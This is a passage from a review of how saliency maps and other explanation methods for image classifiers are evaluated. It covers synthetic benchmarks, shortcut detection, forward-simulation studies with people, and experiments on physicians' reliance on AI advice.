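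Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the same birds into silhouettes. Some species looked identical without colour, which left 47 species. They compared heatmaps from six methods with the measured effects of removing each part, using a similarity score and AUC. The similarity score measures how much the heatmap and the true importance overlap, with 1 as a perfect match. AUC measures how well the heatmap separates important places from random ones.

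| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |

LIME comes last on one score and first on the other. LIME and SHAP used superpixels that followed the bird's outline, so they gave the background little or no importance, which raised their AUC. But they often credited the wrong parts of the bird. The differences in similarity are too small to rank the methods, because the standard deviation for the three highest-scoring methods was about 0.43.

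The framework also includes a test on tables with three columns, where the plain gradient scored almost perfectly (0.98) and integrated gradients scored much lower (0.64). The gap probably reflects the design of the test more than the quality of the methods. The test defined a column's true importance as the effect of lowering its value by one step out of 100, which is very close to what a gradient measures. If it had set each value to zero instead, integrated gradients might well have done better. Even with a synthetic dataset, someone has to decide which change defines importance, and that choice can favour one method.

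### Mosaics of photographs

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) builds on earlier work by Arias-Duart and colleagues, who arranged four real photographs in a square mosaic. Two show the class under test, such as a tabby cat, and two show other classes. A heatmap for "tabby" should put its positive importance on the two cat pictures. The main score is the share of positive importance that falls on those pictures, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

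This test relies on an assumption about the data, that the evidence for a class lies in the pictures of that class. The assumption probably fails for two similar breeds of mountain dog, and scores for them were much lower than for cats and sports cars. Fresz and colleagues point out that a low score can result from a bad explanation of a good network or a faithful explanation of a bad one, so they advise reading the scores together with the network's accuracy.

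For a given network and dataset, the methods ranked in a fairly consistent order across mosaics. Tomsett and colleagues had found agreement between images of at most 0.48. The same measure reached 0.71 for a ResNet50 network on 10,000 mosaics covering 1,000 classes, and 0.88 for cats and sports cars. For the other network, VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. The rankings mostly changed with the dataset and the score. Fresz and colleagues cautiously recommend SHAP and LRP for the large dataset, although no method did well on every score.

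Mosaics can't expose a shortcut within a photograph. If a network recognised cats by the sofa they sit on, a heatmap highlighting the sofa would still fall on the correct picture. A method that marked only a single pixel in the correct picture would also get a perfect score.

These rankings carry over poorly to natural images. Integrated gradients was the best general-purpose method on the cartoon birds but mostly close to guessing on the mosaics. The two tests measure different things, so this doesn't prove that cartoons are misleading, but it does mean that a developer can't choose a method for X-rays from a ranking on birds. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their dataset alongside tests on natural images, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. If a method fails on simple images with a known answer, a developer has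 good reason to distrust it on harder ones, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work on them.

### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for, unlike a developer who receives a finished pneumonia network. To test how much this matters, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

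This time they checked whether each network had learned the cue. They added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on it only if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class. A network could serve as a comparison only if fewer than 10% switched.

When the hand X-rays contained the tag, four gradient-based methods produced heatmaps fairly similar to the correct answer for networks that relied on the tag, with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81. But the heatmaps for networks that ignored the tag also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same answer. For the dog photographs, plain gradients scored slightly higher when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, even if the developer already suspects the tag.

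A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where no heatmap can highlight it. On these X-rays, the heatmaps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The paper concludes that the methods did not reveal the unknown cue. But values below 0.4 mean weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps from those three methods did differ. A developer with only one network would have no second set of heatmaps for comparison, and no reason to connect an odd heatmap with a hospital tag.

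TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the analyst supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the analyst supplied only medical concepts, it gave similar results for both kinds of network. It was poor at detecting the blurred background even when the analyst tested for blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some of these people about possible shortcuts. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, people without a warning gave a median rating of 4 when they saw only the predictions and 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median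 fell to 2 for people who used TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other explanations.

The 2020 study had found similar uncertainty among 54 people. Most users of each type of heatmap said it did not highlight what they expected in the faulty model, yet some still recommended that model. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. The heatmaps would have helped little, since an image's heatmap looked much the same whether the model had trained with the right or the wrong label for that image.

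Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether a network relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for the final test. On simple pictures of shapes, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps, against 50% for guessing. It was right for 80% to 89% of explanations that list the most influential training images. When the cue was a planted square, the classifier was right for 84% of heatmaps even on images that belonged to the class linked to the square but didn't contain it.

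This shows that the 2022 study's negative result is partly due to human perception. The classifier doesn't solve the developer's problem, because it learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was already known. To build such a classifier for the pneumonia network, a developer would first have to think of the hospital marker as a possible cue.

### The tag on the horse pictures

Explanations have nevertheless revealed shortcuts that nobody suspected. Researchers often call such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

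The best-known case in computer vision also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two accurate classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, whose heatmaps for "horse" marked the horse and rider. The other used an older technique called Fisher vectors, and its heatmaps for some pictures marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

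Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the tag could produce the answer "horse" and that some of the older classifier's correct answers depended on it. They are much stronger evidence than the heatmap that prompted them.

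The neural network's heatmaps need the same scrutiny. Accepting them because they mark the expected object would be what *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias. The edits ruled out the tag as the network's main cue for those pictures, but they did not test whether the network recognised the horse, the rider or something else nearby.

In fact, the neural network had its own shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the shortcut. They found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups and the aeroplane pictures formed unusually distinct clusters. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed substantially.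 The heatmaps had contained the information, as Cardozo and colleagues' result would suggest.

### The COVID-19 classifiers

According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave and colleagues suspected beforehand that COVID-19 models were prone to "worst-case confounding", in which a model can simply learn to recognise where an image came from. The data they collected to reproduce earlier work had this flaw. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would also separate the positive from the negative images.

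The first evidence of a problem was that the models lost half of their predictive performance on new X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

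The heatmaps then suggested which differences the models were using. Besides the lungs, the heatmaps highlighted the text and side markers, the image edges and the shoulders. The marker swaps described earlier confirmed one of these cues. To test another, DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the X-ray, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. That increase is consistent with a difference in how the two sources positioned patients.

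The heatmaps therefore helped the researchers turn a general suspicion into specific cues they could test, which is closer to confirming a problem than to discovering one. The case also shows why tests at other hospitals aren't enough. The difference in positioning existed in the Spanish data too, so a model that relied on it could keep some of its accuracy there.

### Faults that explanations missed

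Some shortcuts have no particular location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a collection, the shortcut is available to any model trained on that collection. The detectors found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. This is evidence about the data, and a particular model might not use the shortcut. But if a model did use sharpness, its heatmap could still highlight the lungs and look sensible.

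A heatmap can highlight plausible areas even when the dataset is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that the heatmaps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, but their experiments still showed signs of bias in the data. One network picked out the lungs before another classified the image, so there may have been little else for the heatmap to highlight.

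Of the 2026 chest X-ray studies described earlier, one found the "wiring" shortcut with a concept method, but in another, Pedersen and colleagues could not determine from their probes which of the known cues MedCLIP was using.

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review published in 2026, lists shortcuts in fields from medical imaging to finance. The list is good evidence that shortcuts are common, but we can't use it to estimate how often explanations find them. Suppose 100 networks each have an unsuspected shortcut, and heatmaps reveal ten of them. Those ten discoveries are published. The developers of the other 90 networks see nothing unusual and have nothing to report, so heatmaps appear to have succeeded in every published case.

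This selection effect also hides false alarms. A developer who sees a highlighted tag may report a shortcut without editing the image to check, and the results for networks that ignored the tag suggest that some of these reports would be wrong. People notice failures mainly when another method later reveals what the heatmaps missed, as happened with the aeroplane borders.

Experiments with planted cues avoid the selection effect because the researchers know how many shortcuts there are to find. But the researchers also choose the cues, and a planted tag or stripe may be easier to find than the faults in real data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests may not transfer to practice. As a result, nobody has a reliable estimate of how often explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut in a real vision model.

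Developers can avoid some shortcuts without explaining a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models. It recommends checking the images for problems such as text and differences in patient position before training. For the pneumonia network, a table of marker styles by hospital and diagnosis could reveal the risk before the network makes any decisions.

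## Experiments on predicting a model from its explanation

A heatmap can accurately show what a network relies on without helping people predict the network's output. Suppose a developer has planted markers in images and confirmed that a method highlights the marker whenever the network relies on it. The developer would still need an experiment with people to find out whether those who look at the heatmaps come to expect the label "pneumonia" when the marker is present.

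Researchers seldom run such experiments. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The true share may be higher, because the search would miss studies described in other words, and many of the 18,254 papers presumably had no new method to test. Even if the share were ten times as high, more than 90% of the papers would lack such a study.

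### How forward simulation works

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output with the help of its explanations. A full design has three parts:

1. In the training trials, participants see images together with the model's answers and explanations.
2. In the test trials, they see new images and predict the model's answer, which the experimenter withholds.
3. A control group does the same without explanations.

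The score is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, including its mistakes. Someone who understands that the pneumonia network relies on the marker should predict "pneumonia" for an X-ray that has the marker, even if the lungs are clear.

The control group matters because people can learn a lot from the model's answers alone. The choice of test images matters too. If a network is right about 90% of photographs, a participant who recognises the objects and always predicts the correct label will score 90% without knowing anything about how the network works. With two possible labels and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same strategy scores only 50%.

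Some experimenters also show the explanations during the test trials, which can reveal the answer. A method that drew red heatmaps for "pneumonia" and blue ones for "healthy" would let participants predict perfectly without understanding the network. Hiding the explanations forces participants to apply a rule they learned in training.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested forward simulation with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images, and saw no explanations during the tests. During training, some saw heatmaps from one of six methods, and others saw no explanation. A further group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

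The researchers defined usefulness as a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. They tested three scenarios:

- A network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Participants had to discover this bias.
- A network that distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which people without training in botany find very hard.
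- A standard photo-recognition network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

In this table of usefulness scores, an asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hiding parts of the image) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
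| Smoothed gradient | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted about 82% of the network's answers for the huskies and wolves, compared with 62% for people without explanations. This is good evidence that people can learn about a shortcut from a heatmap. No method improved people's predictions for the foxes.

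Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network used but not what it responded to there. A highlight on the snow is enough to reveal the husky network's rule, but a highlight on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the network responded to the ear's shape, its colour or something else. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that the heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar. This supports their idea, but all the data come from three scenarios, so another difference between the foxes and the other images could have produced the same pattern.

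If the idea is right, heatmaps should be better at revealing a hospital marker than at explaining how a network tells pneumonia from oedema, where the highlights would fall on similar-looking tissue.

Usefulness was also only weakly, and possibly negatively, related to scores on the deletion test. Some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Greater faithfulness may not help people much, but deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so the test may have ranked the methods wrongly.

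### Explanations of wrong answers

People also use explanations to judge whether to believe a model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues) tested this in 19 studies with 50 people each. The studies covered Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which compares an image with one prototype after another along a decision tree) and BagNet, the patch-by-patch network that did best on the cartoon birds. Most of the studies used photographs of 200 bird species, with the species names hidden so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

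In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The gap was widest with ProtoPNet, at 73.2% and 53.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But the study had no group without explanations, so participants may have accepted most predictions because they expected a computer to be right.

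Another task showed four possible labels for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and asked which label was correct. When the network was right, participants using Grad-CAM chose the correct label 71.2% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, though they identified the label the network had chosen in 53.6% of those cases. The heatmaps therefore helped participants somewhat in identifying the network's answer but barely helped them judge whether to believe it.

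BagNet's heatmaps are a clear example of a faithful explanation that people cannot use. BagNet makes one heatmap per label, adds up the values in each and chooses the label with the highest total, so the heatmaps contain its whole final step. To predict its answer, participants only had to find the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. They predicted correctly 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked too much alike.

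ProtoTree failed for a different reason. Participants understood how a decision tree works but could not anticipate how ProtoTree would compare image patches at each branch. In a practice exercise, they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but their ratings of how similar two image patches were had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's ratings (0.06).

The participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy was at least 6.2% higher for low-risk uses, such as naming birds, and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones, such as driving.

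### Ratings, task performance and metrics

Researchers could use questionnaires instead of forward simulation if people's opinions of explanations matched how much they learned from them. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires, task performance and automatic metrics in one experiment. It assigned 166 people, nearly all with degrees in information or communication technology, to Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants studied three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated how often the network recognised that kind of object and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

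The three groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the network or their satisfaction with the heatmaps. The Grad-CAM group's estimates of the network's accuracy were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Grad-CAM users also made significantly fewer mistakes about individual photographs than LIME users did (37% against about 40%). But guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics, including deletion. A developer would therefore choose guided backpropagation based on the metrics and Grad-CAM based on task performance, and would have no reason to prefer any of the three based on the questionnaires.

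Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and the experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether any of the heatmaps helped. Kares and colleagues also checked whether better metric scores went with more accurate estimates. In the LIME group, better deletion scores did, but better insertion scores went with less accurate estimates, although both metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness. Because there were only 12 kinds of object, these associations may partly reflect which objects were easy to judge.

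Optimising explanations for people's approval can make them worse. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people rate explanations from 20 methods. One question tested plausibility by asking whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves. The researchers trained a program to predict the answers and used it to steer RISE, which hides random parts of an image. When they optimised only for the predicted rating, the heatmaps began to mark regions of interest that were not there and to omit others. They warn that such an explainer ignores the model's real behaviour.

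### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Grad-CAM and LIME differ in appearance as well as faithfulness, so comparing them can't show how much faithfulness matters to users. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by making their own explanations, keeping the appearance the same and varying only the correctness.

The researchers used curves instead of images so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each curve had 200 points and wandered up and down at random. The researchers added a 30-point-wide peak to curves of class A and a valley of the same width to curves of class B, each at a random position. The peak or valley was hard to spot because the random ups and downs were about as large. The "AI" always gave the class that the researchers had built in, and no real network was involved.

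A heatmap over the curve marked the region that supposedly determined the answer. In the fully correct version, it covered the peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. Even a correct heatmap did not reveal the answer, because participants still had to notice whether the curve rose or fell there.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, learning the right answer after each one, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmaps were visible throughout. Participants then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

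| Correctness of heatmaps | Average accuracy on test curves | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data fit both no drop and a drop of nearly 15 percentage points. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no significant drop and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

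They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that accuracy had almost no room to fall further, because the group with 70% correct heatmaps was already only about four points above guessing. In an easier task, accuracy might have kept declining.

The average for fully correct heatmaps also combines very different individual scores. Of the 51 people who saw these heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many others stayed near 50%. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, but many people failed even with fully correct ones. Some may have paid attention only to the colours, since 23 people across all the groups described only the heatmap when asked about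 the AI's pattern.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly hardly at all otherwise. A questionnaire would therefore have been least informative about the people who saw misleading explanations.

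Some of these findings probably carry over to images. Correct explanations did not guarantee understanding here, and BagNet's heatmaps suggest the same. People also misjudged their own understanding, and that is unlikely to depend on the use of curves.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. A 70% correct heatmap missed its target by nine points out of 200. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, that would be about ten pixels, less than a third as wide as one Grad-CAM cell. A viewer who saw a metal marker ten pixels from the highlight would probably guess that the highlight referred to the marker. For a cue without a recognisable shape, such as a slight change in texture, the same error might be as harmful as it was on the curves. An overlap of 85% also has no known equivalent in deletion scores, so a developer can't use these results to decide whether a method is correct enough.

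The simulated AI was also always right, for the right reason, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a correct explanation of a faulty network, such as one that relies on the hospital marker. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's correctness separately from that of its explanations.

### Scorecards for a vision transformer

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents an explanation that people should be able to apply step by step. For one label of a vision transformer, the method finds recurring parts of images and gives each a few points. A part earns its points if it covers enough of the photograph, and the answer is yes if the total reaches a threshold. On the card for "school bus", which requires 5 points, a photograph of a bus earned 14 and one of an ambulance earned 2 for its wheels.

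The cards agree well with the transformer on typical images, reaching 98.4% across 20 randomly chosen labels when yes and no answers count equally. They agree less on similar-looking objects. Among images from the five most similar classes, the cards rejected only 62% of those the transformer rejected.

Thirty people tried to predict the transformer's answers from cards for prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. The experimenters never named the objects. Participants studied each card with six worked examples and then predicted yes or no for eight new photographs. They matched the transformer on 60.4% of the photographs, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Perfect use of the cards would have given 87.5%.

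Participants did best on photographs of the object itself (79.3%). On three photographs that the card accepted but the transformer rejected, they matched the transformer only 30.0% of the time. Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that people followed the card there instead of the model. If so, people could use the card as an explanation, but its errors misled them.

However, no group saw the worked examples without the card. A participant could have guessed from the examples that the model detected beagles, then said yes to every beagle and no to everything else. Because of how the researchers selected the photographs, this strategy would also have scored exactly 87.5%, so the overall result can't show whether participants used the card or recognised the object.

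The photographs of similar-looking objects are more informative. Participants said yes to 63% to 70% of those the card accepted and 47% of those it rejected. Participants who recognized the object perfectly would have said yes to none of them. The difference suggests that the cards had some influence, although the accepted photographs may have looked more like the object.

### Predicting without understanding, and the reverse

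In forward simulation, successful prediction counts as evidence of understanding. The experiment with the curves casts some doubt on this. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers from fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two named none. Some of these 11 may have understood more than they could put into words, since the pattern was abstract and unfamiliar. Others may have learned to match highlighted shapes to answers without knowing what made the answers differ.

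A wrong theory can predict a model's answers well when few test cases distinguish it from the right one, as with the claim that COMPAS used race. Suppose a network relies entirely on the marker in an X-ray. Of 100 test X-rays, 90 show either both the cloudy patch and the marker or neither, and 10 show only one of them. A participant who believes the network relies on the patch will predict its answers correctly for the 90 and incorrectly for the 10. Experimenters can fix this by including many images for which the likely theories predict different answers, and scoring those separately. The husky experiment partly did this by including many animals that the network had misclassified.

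People can also identify the pattern a model uses without being able to predict its outputs well. Of the 17 people who named the right pattern after seeing 85% correct heatmaps, nine scored below 80% on the test curves. Baer and colleagues point out that some brief answers, such as a mention of "peaks", may have suggested more understanding than the participants had. A clearer example is an engineer who knows that a network recognises the hospital by faint scanner noise. The engineer could be unable to predict a single label, because nobody can see the noise, yet still understand the network well enough to correct the training data.

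Good predictions on well-chosen images are fairly strong evidence that someone understands what the model responds to. Poor predictions are weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because a person may know the right rule but be unable to apply it by eye.

### What people already know

People also use what they know about the subject to interpret explanations. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that this knowledge is essential for some purposes. They distinguish three things a person might want to know about an image: the true label, the model's label and whether the model is wrong.

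An explanation computed only from the model and the image can provably help people predict the model's label. But once people have seen that label, the explanation can't help them judge whether the label is wrong unless they bring some knowledge of the task. It contains no information about the correct label beyond what the model and the image already provide.

Their example is an alien who cannot read human languages and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with sports, but can't tell whether the link makes sense. Similarly, a heatmap on the hospital marker helps a radiologist doubt the label only because the radiologist knows that a piece of metal is not a sign of pneumonia.

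The proof assumes that the model's label is the best guess the model can provide. If a network's heatmaps tended to look scattered when it was wrong, someone who had seen enough past cases could treat this as a warning without knowing anything about the disease. Kim and colleagues' results with Grad-CAM suggest that such signs are weak. Their participants knew little about birds. When the network was wrong, participants often identified the label it had chosen, but they identified the correct label no more often than by guessing.

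Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A simulated model offered a prediction and highlighted the feature it had supposedly relied on. For some participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", so these participants could not use what they knew about income. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

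The researchers then looked at the 70 participants who believed that income rises with age and education, and that education matters more. When the model's prediction fitted this belief and the explanation highlighted education, they agreed 90.7% of the time. When the explanation for the same prediction highlighted age instead, they agreed 83.6% of the time. When the prediction went against what education would suggest, they agreed at most 25% of the time. The explanation affected agreement, but much less than whether participants found the prediction believable.

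Results from familiar images are hard to generalise because people have prior knowledge of what the images show. People who learn that a network relies on snow already know what snow is and that it isn't part of a husky. A lay participant looking at an X-ray may not know what the metal marker is, but could still learn to predict "pneumonia" whenever it appears. That participant could pass a forward simulation test without realising that anything was wrong.

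Chen and colleagues suggest adding some of the missing knowledge to the explanation, such as how often the model is right when it relies on a given feature.

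## Experiments with physicians

Experiments with physicians test whether seeing explanations helps them make better diagnoses, which is what a hospital most wants to know. An explanation succeeds if it improves their decisions, even if nobody understands the network any better. Forward simulation instead tests whether people can predict the network's label, which a radiologist seldom has to do because the software displays it.

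*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how well it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Even though their decisions improved, participants did not report understanding the system better.

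### Appropriate reliance

Physicians rely on advice appropriately if they follow it when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that definitions vary. A physician can follow correct advice for a bad reason, so *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also considers the grounds for accepting it. Most experiments record only whether the final diagnosis matches the advice.

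Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, which *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases less closely.

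An explanation can raise physicians' accuracy while making them over-rely more on the network. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and physicians follow 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. If an explanation makes them follow 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, although they now catch only 30% of the network's errors instead of 50%. With a network that is right only 60% of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy from 68% to 66%.

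Experimenters need to report results for right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. They did better overall with explanations but showed no sign of having learned to tell right advice from wrong.

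### Highlighted regions and comparison images

Prinster and colleagues (2024) studied 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all in the United States. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison, much like the output of a prototype network.

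| Advice | Accuracy with highlighted regions | Accuracy with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference between the explanations was statistically significant when the advice was right but not when it was wrong. Each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Whether the advice was right mattered far more than the type of explanation. Accuracy was about 60 to 70 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong. Harder images can't account for this drop, because every X-ray appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others.

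Highlighted regions also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust" and warn that it could increase over-reliance. The physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

One of the largest gains from highlighting was for a rib fracture. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 64% with boxes and 46% with comparison images. A box around a rib shows the physician where to look, which can help even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. The boxes in this experiment couldn't reflect that, because no network was involved. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison images. No group received advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes raised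 accuracy or the comparison images lowered it.

### Right and wrong explanations

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did include advice without an explanation. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, deliberately excluding specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The advice was right 70% of the time. Each participant got advice alone for 20 X-rays, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, advice with a text explanation for 20, and advice with both for 20.

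A real vision-language model produced the advice and the texts. Three radiologists then rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from whether it was faithful. An explanation could be mostly right even when the advice was wrong, for example if it accurately described a cloudy patch but the model named the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more correct and a less correct half, which gives four situations:

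| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing: supports a right diagnosis | Confusing: may lead the physician to reject it |
| Wrong advice | Misleading: makes the error believable | Revealing: may expose the error |

Averaged over all X-rays, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Text was especially harmful in the misleading situation, where participants who saw it were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than with no explanation.

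Text combined with a heatmap worked best when the explanation was convincing or revealing. Participants' accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation. But participants liked text alone best and heatmaps alone least. On average, they thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

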